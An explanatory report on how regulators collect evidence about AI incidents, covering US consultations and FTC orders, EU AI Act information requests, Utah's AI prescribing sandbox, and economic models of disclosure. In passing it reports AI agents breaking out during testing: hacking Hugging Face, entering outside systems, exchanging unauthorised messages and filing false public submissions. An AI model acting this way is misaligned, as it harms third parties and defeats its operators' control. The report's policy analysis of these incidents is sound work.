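In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests advanced models, published a request for information (RFI) on the security of AI agents and gave the public until 9 March to reply. It asked about threats to agents and how to secure them and measure their security. In February, another part of NIST took comments on how to identify and authorise agents. Such notices can draw a large response, as in 2025, when a White House RFI on its AI Action Plan brought in more than 10,000 comments. But commenters choose whether to respond, so their comments are not a representative sample, and a firm with an embarrassing incident has little reason to disclose it on a public docket.

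Workshops let officials question people directly. NIST held one on AI incidents on 14 May 2026 and published its findings in November as Internal Report 8621, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report lists more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It leads to work on updating NIST's guidance on cybersecurity incidents, collecting evidence, and deciding which duties fall on developers, deployers and users.

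Much of the workshop was spent defining terms. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the day, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among firms, researchers and governments from a formal notice to a designated authority. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, distinguished unintentional harm, attacks on an AI system, and deliberate misuse. Another presentation, on the NIST website, compared the data that existing schemes collect, from American medical device reports to SB 53, for an international standard on AI incident reports. This work is useful because firms cannot count incidents consistently until they agree on a definition.

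Workshop participants can only share what they know. Claude models had entered outside systems in January and April, but Anthropic did not discover either case until after 23 July, so even the most candid employee could not have mentioned them at the 14 May workshop.

A voluntary questionnaire at least puts the same questions to every firm. The best-known one for AI is the OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The OECD launched the framework in February 2025 and publishes the answers. By that September, 20 organisations had reported, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The questionnaire has seven sections, on subjects such as risk evaluation, security and governance. On incidents, firms describe whether they document their response and how they share information with others. They do not have to give the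 number of incidents, so two firms with equally good procedures could submit the same answer even if one had 500 incidents and the other had none.

American agencies have a legal reason to prefer broad requests for evidence. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or firms, even when answering is voluntary. General requests for public comment are exempt. An agency in a hurry will therefore tend either to publish a broad request or to put precise questions to at most nine firms. The second approach is workable for the most capable models, since few firms develop them.

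### Orders to named firms

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, took that second option in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they test and monitor for harmful effects before and after release, how they limit use by children and teenagers, how they make money from users' engagement, and what they do with personal information from the conversations.

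The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The commission may require answers under oath. A firm that has not replied 30 days after a notice of default owes a daily penalty, originally $100 and now several hundred dollars after inflation adjustments. That sum is negligible for Meta or Alphabet, and the commission's effective means of compelling a reply is a court order. A wilfully false statement in a required report can bring up to three years in prison.

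Such orders produce material that no consultation would, including internal test results and the firm's own monitoring data, but they are slow. The FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff published their report in September 2024. A chatbot company will have replaced its models several times in that period.

The European Commission has had comparable powers over general-purpose AI models only since 2 August 2026. Before then it depended on companies' goodwill. According to The Next Web, it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some developers of the most advanced models were asked about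 protecting models from theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. More than 30 firms were asked about copyright, some of them because they had ignored informal requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also links the figure of 30 to safety, but Euractiv's narrower account is probably right because it interviewed the commissioner.

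OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about their agents' hacks, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both firms formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By November, the Commission was asking for more. According to a Commission spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the firms had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open in December or January.

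Article 91 of the EU AI Act governs these requests. According to the text reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Power to request documentation and information*, the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the firm. The European Commission's *Article 91* page says a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The firm must then supply the information.

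The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A firm with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Negligence is enough for a fine, so an AI firm that carelessly undercounts its incidents is at risk in the EU, though the same mistake in an answer to an American RFI would probably carry no penalty. "Incomplete" also covers answers that are true but selective, a much more likely fault in a submission that lawyers have checked.

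The Commission's position is weaker because the Act exempts research and both firms' agents escaped during testing. Stanciuc reports that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the law extends that far. A firm could argue that a request about exempt activity has no legal basis. That would be risky, because a refusal or misleading reply can be fined on its own, according to a lawyer quoted by The Next Web.

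The other weakness is staffing. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, the signatories ask for more capacity to check what providers declare. If the answers fall short, the AI Office can evaluate a model directly and demand access to it, including its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. But it will rarely do so if its staff don't have time to check the answers.

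### What companies send when they choose the evidence

The best studies of the evidence that firms volunteer are about the tobacco industry. In 2012, the UK Department of Health consulted on standardised packaging, which would put every brand of cigarettes in the same drab pack without logos. A systematic review it had commissioned found 37 studies on the subject. The four largest tobacco companies in the UK opposed the plan and said the evidence was inadequate. In July 2013, the government decided to wait for more evidence.

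In *A critical evaluation of the volume, relevance and quality of evidence submitted by the tobacco industry to oppose standardised packaging of tobacco products* (2014), Hatchard, Fooks and colleagues examined everything the four companies cited. They recorded whether each item was about standardised packaging, had ties to the tobacco industry, and was published in a peer-reviewed journal. They then compared the companies' evidence with the studies in the systematic review. A second person coded all the material again and agreed with the first 94.7% of the time.

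The companies cited 143 pieces of evidence and used 77 of them to argue that standardised packaging "won't work". Only 17 of the 77 dealt with standardised packaging. Of those 17, 14 had industry connections and none had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The companies' evidence on standardised packaging was significantly less likely to be independent or peer reviewed than the review's evidence (p < 0.0001).

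The more relevant evidence was also weaker, as the 26 items about packaging of any kind were of significantly lower quality than the 51 about other matters. Presumably the companies could cite respectable research on related subjects, but relied on work that the industry had some hand in to answer the government's question. A reader who judged the submissions by the overall quality of their references would have trusted them too much.

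Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues (2014), in *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*, studied how tobacco companies used the research they cited. They checked quotations against the original publications and analysed the companies' criticism of studies favouring the measure. The companies misquoted published work in their submissions. They also imitated scientific criticism, for example by demanding perfect methods and by attacking studies one at a time, as a lawyer might, without weighing what the studies showed together. In a third practice, which the researchers called "evidential landscaping", the companies promoted a parallel body of evidence on other causes of smoking and left out relevant evidence they held themselves.

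Both teams belonged to a tobacco control research group at the University of Bath, and they had to use some judgement to decide whether an item was relevant or a quotation misleading. The counts on peer review are harder to dispute. The tobacco industry is also an extreme case because it has a long record of deceiving governments about its product, and it would be unfair to assume that AI firms behave as badly.

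Relevance is the easiest criterion to apply to AI, because an official can pick out the items in a firm's submission that concern the harm in question without technical knowledge. Peer review and independence are less suitable, because a firm's logs have neither, yet they may be the only evidence that an incident took place. It makes more sense to ask whether an outsider could check the claim against the underlying records. The tobacco finding that should worry AI regulators most is the omission of company-held evidence, because AI firms hold so much of the evidence and can submit it selectively without saying anything false.

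Submissions also influence policy. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined over 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them from 1994 to 2001. Business interests sent about 57% of the comments, and public interest groups about 6%. The study compared what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between proposal and final version. Agencies moved rules towards what business commenters wanted but not towards what other non-governmental commenters wanted, and business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

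This does not prove that agencies were biased, because businesses may have sent better information, and a rule that changes after good evidence arrives is a sign that consultation works. The study also covered everyday rules that attracted few comments, whereas rules on AI attract many. Even so, the result is a reason to record who did and did not answer a consultation before treating the answers as representative.

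### OpenAI's request to strengthen a law it had opposed

On 21 August 2026, a month after it admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI had fought the law before it passed, and in 2025 had urged Governor Newsom to let firms meet the state's requirements by complying with federal or European commitments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company now wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents and have stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. No other major AI lab had asked for changes to the law.

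People usually give more credit to a statement that goes against the speaker's interest. OpenAI's request deserves some credit because it asked for duties that would bind OpenAI and publicly reversed the company's position. But the hack had changed the company's interests. Tougher rules were likely by then, and a firm that proposes the wording is more likely to get rules it can accept. OpenAI would also have to improve its monitoring after the breach whatever the law said, so a legal duty would burden it less than it would burden a rival that had not started. The request would look much the same whether OpenAI acted from conscience or self-interest, and officials don't need to settle which it was.

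OpenAI's claim that SB 53 did not reach the Hugging Face breach can be checked without trusting the company, because it agrees with what California's own officials said at the hearing on 10 August. The proposed wording can also be tested against known incidents. By Constantin's account, OpenAI would limit serious incidents to conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. That definition covers the Hugging Face hack and probably the break-ins by Claude models. The word "could" extends it to near misses, which is an improvement on the present law.

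But an event must meet both conditions, so the definition covers the accident OpenAI had already had to explain in public and leaves out most of the others. The 20 visa applications and the false murder tip went through public forms, so they bypassed no security controls. The agent that attacked an open-source project in the British test was not clearly seeking confidential information. The agents that exchanged unauthorised messages inside OpenAI in May had not yet affected a third party. A chatbot that encourages a user to attempt suicide falls far outside the definition.

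The state also learns nothing from a duty to monitor unless the law requires developers to report what they find. Like most submissions about what a law should say, the proposal contains no count of incidents. California could use it as a draft amendment and as a sign of what one firm would accept, but would still have to ask OpenAI what had happened and how often.

### Rewriting "What harms have you seen?"

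A firm can easily answer a question about what harms it has seen without giving useful information. The question does not define "harms", and the firm can choose which products and period to cover. A firm that did not look for harms can truthfully say it has seen none. If a firm leaves the answer blank, the regulator cannot tell whether the firm found nothing, never looked, or preferred not to say.

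Suppose an official wants to know about AI agents that escape their operators' control. The existing federal definition of a control incident will do, and the single question becomes six:

1. Between 1 January and 30 June 2026, how many control incidents, as the October 2026 federal guidance defines them, involved models that you trained? Include unreleased models, and tests that contractors or governments ran.
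2. Count each agent run as one incident, however many actions the agent took. For each incident, give the dates on which it happened, you detected it, and you first told anyone outside the company. Report near misses separately in the same way.
3. How many agent runs took place in the period, and in how many did the agent have access to the internet?
4. How many of those runs did you check for incidents? State how you chose them and whether people, software or both did the checking.
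5. Who first noticed each incident: your monitoring system, an employee, an outside tester, or the victim?
6. If your answer to question 1 is zero, state which applies: you searched as described and found none; you did not search; or you found events that you judged to fall outside the definition. In the last case, give the number and the condition that each event failed to meet.

Question 6 requires firms with nothing to report to say so in a signed statement, called a *nil return*. Its last option reveals the judgements that SB 53 lets firms make in private. Question 2 makes every firm count cases like the visa applications in the same way. Someone still has to define a "run", and people will disagree about how the definition applies to a long task shared by many agents.

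The exposure and detection questions can reverse a ranking. Take two invented firms that each checked a random sample of their runs:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs in the period | 40 million | 5 million |
| Runs checked | 2 million | 50,000 |
| Control incidents found | 12 | 3 |
| Incidents per million runs checked | 6 | 60 |

Firm A would have reported four times as many incidents as Firm B in answer to the original question, but its rate is a tenth of Firm B's. Firm B's three incidents are too few to estimate its rate precisely. The comparison also fails if one firm checked only runs that already looked suspicious, so question 4 covers how the firm chose the runs it checked. The Commission's questions in November, as its spokesperson described them, covered the number of incidents but not the number of runs.

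The same six questions can go into an RFI or an information order. A firm may ignore an RFI, but the agency can publish a list of the firms it wrote to and mark those that did not reply. An information order should require a senior employee to sign the answers and the firm to keep the records that support them.

The regulator should also ask about the same period again a few months later. If Anthropic had received these questions on 1 July 2026 and replied on 15 July, it could honestly have reported no break-ins. By mid-September, an honest answer about the same six months would have included the break-ins from January and April.

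## Collecting evidence in regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a firm tests a product under relaxed rules and shares data with the regulator. Officials can decide beforehand what the firm must record, who checks it and what would stop the trial, whereas an official who questions a firm months after an incident depends on what the firm recorded at the time. The firm accepts these terms because it wants permission to do something the ordinary rules forbid. Utah law, for example, reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but since January 2026 the state has let an AI service called Doctronic renew prescriptions.

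### From application to exit

A company that wants to join Utah's sandbox sends a proposal to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, outside clinicians and a working group of the state's Medical Licensing Board review medical proposals, and most applicants revise theirs several times. A company may suggest its own safety benchmarks, but the office and the agency that regulates the relevant profession must approve them.

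The contract then sets the test plan: which patients the AI may treat, which drugs it may choose, when it must hand a case to a person, and how often physicians must agree with it before they check its work less closely. During the trial, the company sends monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports on physicians' agreement with the AI, the cases it stopped or handed over, and users' complaints. It must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. After any of these events, physicians go back to reviewing every decision.

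Officials and companies can also renegotiate which data to collect. About three months into the refill trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded two monthly reports and an agreement with the company to collect core safety figures first and most measures of benefit later. The office therefore had no robust evidence yet that the service helped anyone. Putting safety first makes sense, but it meant that nobody could weigh the risks against the benefits when 11 members of the medical board asked the state to halt the trial that March.

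### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

Article 57 of the EU AI Act obliges every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other countries. The firm and the national authority agree on a written plan, and the authority can suspend the trial if it finds a significant risk that nobody can mitigate. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the firm's activities, the results and the lessons. Firms have reason to want a favourable report, because they may use it as evidence that their product complies with the Act.

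The European Commission and the AI Board, a committee of the member states, may see a firm's sandbox exit report only if the firm agrees. The public may see it only if both the firm and the national authority agree. A firm whose trial went badly can therefore keep the details within one country. National authorities must also publish annual reports, or summaries of them, that cover incidents and lessons learned. Other regulators will probably learn more from these than from exit reports.

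Article 57 also protects participants from administrative fines under the Act if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. Without that protection, a firm that showed officials a breach would be giving them evidence they could use to fine it. The firm must still compensate anyone it harms. The protection covers fines under another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in supervising the trial.

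Under Article 58, a sandbox must be open to any firm that meets its published criteria, and the authority must answer applications within three months. Article 59 lets participants use personal data collected for other purposes to develop AI in certain areas of public interest, such as health. They must delete the data afterwards.

Article 60 covers real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox. The firm submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, and the plan generally counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. A test can last six months and be extended once for six more. The people involved must give informed consent, and the firm must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The firm must report serious incidents during the test and the outcome when it ends, but no official writes an exit report and the firm gets no protection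 from fines.

The Act originally required national sandboxes to be running by 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the deadline by a year. Spain started early with a pilot that admitted 12 high-risk systems in 2025, and its AI agency then published 16 guides to complying with the Act. The guides help other firms, but other regulators cannot learn from them how often the 12 systems went wrong. The number of sandboxes now operating depends on the definition, because data protection authorities in France and Denmark were running their own AI sandboxes before the Act required any.

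### The acne pilot and the rule of three

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot with Nolla Health, whose app assesses mild acne and issues first-time prescriptions. The app uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and it can choose only from pre-approved topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of physician review.

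ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The AI then prescribes by itself, and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards each day. According to Bruce, this stage ends at the 500th patient, but ASCO's article says it covers 500 patients, which would make 600 in all. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The state's general description is stricter: two physicians approve each prescription at first, the AI must reach 95% agreement with them, and later checks cover at least 10% of prescriptions every month.

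Suppose that 500 patients use the app and none comes to harm. The true rate of harm could still be well above zero. If every patient has the same small chance *p* of harm, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* patients escape it is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would have harmed at least one patient more than 95% of the time. So

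(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 500 cases and no harm, the upper bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. If the app then treated 100,000 people, a harm rate of 0.6%, which the trial could not rule out, would mean 600 people harmed.

| Patients, none harmed | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm | Chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 harm at least once |
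|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

The right-hand column gives the chance that a trial of each size would detect a harm that affects one patient in 10,000. With 500 patients, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%. The state would need some 30,000 patients with no cases before it could conclude that the harm was rarer than one in 10,000. Catastrophic risks are rarer still, and no sandbox is large enough to measure them.

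Even the 0.6% bound is too favourable to the AI. During the first 100 cases, a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, so a clean result reflects both the AI and the physician. Only the other 400 cases test the AI alone, which raises the bound to 0.75%. The cases may also not be independent, since a faulty update could make the app misread every patient's photographs for a day. If the company replaced the model halfway through, the earlier cases would be much weaker evidence about the new one.

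The rule also holds only if somebody would notice the harm. A physician who reviews yesterday's prescriptions sees the photograph, the answers and the drug, but not the reaction that appears three weeks later. If a patient wrongly tells the app that she is not pregnant, the physician reads the same wrong answer. The test plan also has to define "harm" before anyone can count zero harms, because some acne creams commonly irritate the skin.

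### "No adverse events" in the refill trial

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. A regulator should ask how a company arrived at such a figure. Doctronic, which has a longer record in the sandbox, advertises 97% agreement with physicians, but Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports that the rate was 91% before a secondary review. If the second physician looked only at cases where the first had disagreed, the review could raise the figure but not lower it, because nobody rechecked cases where the first physician had wrongly agreed. Yesil adds that agreement measures whether the AI followed the protocol and does not prove that its refills prevent harm over time.

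Doctronic also says that it has had no adverse events. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data behind these claims, which the radio station KUER published in October. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article on a physician's blog, reports from these data that patients made 2,317 refill requests between January and September, and that the AI completed fewer than 600. Dividing three by all the requests gives an upper bound of 0.13% on the adverse event rate, but dividing it by 600 gives 0.5%, nearly four times as high. The higher figure is fairer because refills that the AI never completed don't test its safety.

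The same data contain 13 renewals flagged for safety in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. These cases are more useful to the regulator than the absence of adverse events, because officials can examine each one to find out what the AI missed. It may have missed information it was never given. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found nothing in the public materials to show that Doctronic can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. Some drugs on its list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use. A reviewer with no more information than the AI would often agree with its mistakes.

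### Who gets in

Sandbox results come from an unusually favourable set of firms and cases. A company that expects its product to fail will not apply. Officials then pick the most promising applicants, and they should, because the public will be using the product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test uses where a wrong answer would do greater harm that is harder to undo. Its prescribing pilots have so far excluded controlled substances, emergency care and unstable patients.

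Nolla's pilot also excludes anyone under 18, people with severe acne and women who are pregnant or breastfeeding. These limits protect patients, but they leave the state with no evidence about teenagers, the group in which acne is most common. If the company later asked to treat teenagers, its record with adults would be weak support for the request.

Being watched also changes behaviour. A company whose licence to operate depends on the trial will probably answer complaints faster and put its best staff on the project, and physicians may review more carefully when they know the state will read the results. This extra care makes the product safer in the sandbox than it will be later. But a watched firm also finds and records more of its incidents, so the rate of *reported* harm could fall after a product leaves the sandbox even while the true rate rises.

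### What the British evaluations measured

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the best-known sandbox, for financial products, in 2016. According to its review a year later, *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, the FCA received 146 applications to the first two rounds and accepted 50, of which 41 reached testing. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round moved towards a wider launch, and at least 40% received investment during or after their tests. The FCA required every firm to have a plan for closing its test with as little harm to customers as possible, but the review's headline measures did not include the number of customers harmed.

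Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues later found, in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than firms that did not enter, and were 50% more likely to raise any. Investors evidently valued admission. This finding is useful to a ministry that wants to help start-ups, but it does not show whether customers of sandbox firms lost less money than other customers. To find out, a regulator would need complaints and compensation figures for both groups over several years.

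### What officials see only in a sandbox

Despite these biases, Utah's officials learned things about Doctronic that they would not have found out from a consultation. The company gave them its analyses of cases in which the AI and the physicians disagreed, graded by medical risk. In the early months the grades ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The officials also had an outside report on attempts to break the system, which identified potential weaknesses under hostile use. Most of this evidence concerns near misses, which a firm could withhold if it were only answering a request for information.

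Officials could also act on the evidence during the trial. The original contract let the AI start renewing prescriptions without prior approval after 250 prescriptions in total, subject to the office's consent. The state changed the threshold to 250 within each group of medicines, so easy renewals in one group no longer count towards the threshold for another. It also removed two drugs from the list.

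The reliability of conclusions drawn from raw data depends on who examines the data. The office says that it verifies companies' key figures, but Nonalgorithmic reported in November that the state was only then reviewing Doctronic's figures, using 10 volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, found that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The medical licensing board learned of the trial from the news. When the board's members asked for a halt, the office refused and called the platform safe, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, which notes that licensed physicians were overseeing that phase. The office's safety finding therefore applied to the AI under physician oversight and was weak evidence for letting the AI work alone.

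Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft Utah law, posted on 24 November, that would keep clinical AI inside the state's sandbox unless a clinician meaningfully reviews each output before it reaches the patient. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count, so Nolla's app could not move to the ordinary market on the terms of its later stages. Under current rules, a pilot can run for one year, with up to two one-year extensions. Nolla would have to treat about 10,000 people a year for all three years, without one serious harm, to show that such harm affects fewer than one patient in 10,000.

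## The incentives that make a firm report or stay silent

Doctronic showed Utah's officials its near misses because it needed their permission to operate. Most AI firms need no such permission, so when one finds an incident that nobody else knows about, it can weigh the downsides of reporting it against the risk that someone else finds out. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1980s, mostly through sellers who know more about a product than their customers do. They first argued that firms would tell the truth without a law requiring it.

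### Why silence ought to give a firm away

Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a seller who can withhold facts about a product but cannot lie about them. Buyers know that a seller with good news would want to share it, so they treat silence as bad news. Any seller whose product is better than buyers assume therefore gains by disclosing the facts.

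Suppose 100 firms run AI agents, in five equal groups with 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 incidents per million runs. If no firm published its rate, a regulator would assume the average of 20 for all of them. The firms with rates of 0 and 10 would look better if they published, so they do. The average among the silent firms is now 30, so the firms with a rate of 20 publish as well. That raises the average to 35, the firms with a rate of 30 publish, and the regulator can work out that the last twenty have a rate of 40. Economists call this *unravelling*.

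If AI firms behaved this way, regulators would hardly need reporting laws. But the argument assumes that a firm can prove its rate, that publishing costs it nothing, and that everyone knows the firm has a rate to publish. Ronald Dye (1985) dropped the last assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. In his model, if investors cannot tell whether a manager has any news, a manager with bad news can pass for one who has none by staying silent.

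Suppose now that half the firms in each group of the same 100 have never searched their logs. Of the 50 that have searched, the 30 with rates of 0, 10 and 20 publish. The 20 with rates of 30 and 40 stay silent, as do the 50 that haven't searched. The average rate among these 70 silent firms is about 24, so a regulator who reasons perfectly will guess 24 for each of them. A firm with a rate of 30 therefore looks better by staying silent than by publishing.

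This describes the AI industry in 2026 fairly well. Anthropic did not know about the January and April break-ins until it went looking. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers quickly identified incidents similar to OpenAI's at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. In June, a regulator could have concluded very little from any firm's silence.

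Silence becomes more informative as more firms search. If 90 of the 100 firms had searched, the silent firms would be the 10 that had not searched and the 18 searchers with a rate of 40. Their average rate would be about 33, so firms with a rate of 30 would now do better to publish. A signed nil return has the same effect, because a firm that searched must say so and can no longer pass for one that did not.

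### The cost of reporting and the risk of discovery

Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that telling the truth is free, but it can be expensive for an AI firm. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

Let *C* be the total cost to a firm of reporting an incident, including lawsuits, lost customers and the investigation. If the firm stays silent, outsiders discover the incident with probability *q*. The firm then bears the same costs, plus a penalty *F* for having concealed it. Silence therefore costs q(C + F) on average, and a firm that cares only about money reports if

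C ≤ q(C + F).

In an invented example, reporting an incident costs a firm $10 million. If the firm conceals the incident, outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering it, and the firm then bears the same $10 million plus a fine. With a fine of $1 million, silence costs 0.2 × $11 million = $2.2 million on average, so the firm stays silent. A regulator could raise the fine to $40 million, which would raise the average cost of silence to 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million. Or it could leave the fine at $1 million and protect firms that report, so that reporting costs only $2.2 million. Either change would make reporting cost the same as silence, so the firm would no longer gain by staying silent.

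California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If reporting would cost a firm $10 million, and discovery would cost it the same amount plus the fine, the firm would expect to save money by reporting only if it put its chance of discovery at 91% or more.

The fine needed without any protection is C(1 − q)/q. The table keeps the cost of an unprotected report at 10.

| Chance that outsiders discover the incident | Fine needed without protection | Protected cost of reporting that is low enough with a fine of 1 |
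|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 40 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 8.8 |

Some incidents are much more likely to be discovered than others. Hugging Face identified its breach before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could not have expected to keep it quiet for long. Nobody in Philadelphia was likely to trace the false murder tip to a Claude model. A modest fine for staying silent will bring in reports of the first kind of incident but not the second, so the regulator will mostly receive reports of incidents that would have become public anyway.

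Protection also has to be limited to firms that report. If the government cut the cost of an incident to 2.2 even for firms that concealed it, silence would cost only 0.2 × 3.2 = 0.64 and the firm would again not report. A general limit on AI firms' liability would weaken the incentive to report, even if its supporters presented it as a way to encourage openness.

The model underestimates voluntary reporting. Where no law requires a report there is no fine, and the condition becomes C ≤ qC, so a firm would report only if discovery were certain. Yet Anthropic announced break-ins that the victims might never have traced to it, and told the State Department about the visa applications. Firms evidently also care about their standing with officials, the scandal if a cover-up comes out, employees who might talk, and sometimes safety itself. Some of these belong in *F*, and others reduce *C*. Their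 size is unknown and probably differs between firms, so it would be unwise to design a reporting system around the most forthcoming firm.

The model also treats reporting as a yes-or-no choice, but a firm can report and disclose very little. A vague report carries less legal risk because it gives a plaintiff less to use against the firm, and California's "short and plain statement" requirement allows considerable vagueness. A fine for not reporting does not discourage vague reports.

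### How a duty to report can stop firms from looking

The strongest argument against a duty to report is that a firm can escape it by not looking for harm. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (2012) make this argument in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. They accept that mandatory disclosure is better once a firm has information, since consumers can use it. But a firm that is free to hide bad results has more reason to run tests, and the extra testing can be worth more than the disclosures that a duty would force.

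Suppose, in the example above, that a search of old logs costs 1 and has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw, and that finding the flaw early saves the firm 8. With no duty to report, the search is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the firm searches and quietly fixes what it finds. If the regulator adds a duty to report with a fine of 40, finding the flaw costs the firm 10 whether it reports the flaw or conceals it. The search is then worth 0.3 × (8 − 10) = −0.6, even before subtracting the cost of the search. The firm stops searching, so any flaw remains and the regulator receives no report.

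If the regulator keeps the fine at 1 and cuts the cost of reporting to 2.2, the search is worth 0.3 × (8 − 2.2) = 1.74, so the firm searches and reports. These sums ignore the chance that outsiders find the flaw first, but a 20% chance would not change any of the decisions. The large fine and the protection looked equally good when the firm already knew about the incident, but the large fine discourages the firm from searching and the protection encourages it. For AI, the effect on searching matters more, because so many of the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed for months.

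Polinsky and Shavell reach the same result for firms that are liable only when they have been negligent. If a firm must pay for all the harm its product causes, regardless of fault, it gains nothing by hiding the risk, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. AI firms do not currently face such liability. However, the model concerns consumers deciding what to buy, and a regulator's interests are somewhat different. If firms look for problems and fix them but conceal what they found, products may become safer, but officials will not know how often things go wrong.

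It is hard to know how strongly this would affect frontier developers. They have to monitor their models anyway, to improve them and to catch customers who misuse them, and no reporting law is likely to stop that. But nobody required Anthropic's wider search of its old transcripts in August, and a firm facing a large penalty for each discovery might well have decided against such a search. Arnold and Llerena raise the same worry about duties tied to risk assessments.

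The usual answer is to require firms to look for harm as well as report it. If the law says that a developer must check a set share of its agent runs, a firm that avoids looking is already in breach. A duty to keep records also helps, because an investigator may later read logs that the firm chose not to read. This raises the chance of discovery and gives the firm less reason to avoid looking.

A monitoring duty works only as well as officials can judge the monitoring, though. They can easily count the runs a firm checked, but they need access and skill to tell whether it used a careful reviewer or a filter that almost never raises an alarm. Reporting duties also leave gaps, and in medicine and workplace safety large numbers of events have gone unreported despite them.

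Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to make reporting less burdensome without changing anyone's liability. A firm could send a simple notice during an emergency and a full report once the incident is over. Periodic reports would spare firms from rushing an assessment just before a release, an argument they credit to the evaluation group METR. The law could also let firms anonymise and combine their reports, so that no firm suffers for having uncovered a problem. This seems reasonable for near misses, but for a break-in it would withhold too much information, because officials could not go back to the firm and ask to see the logs.

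### Lower penalties for firms that come forward

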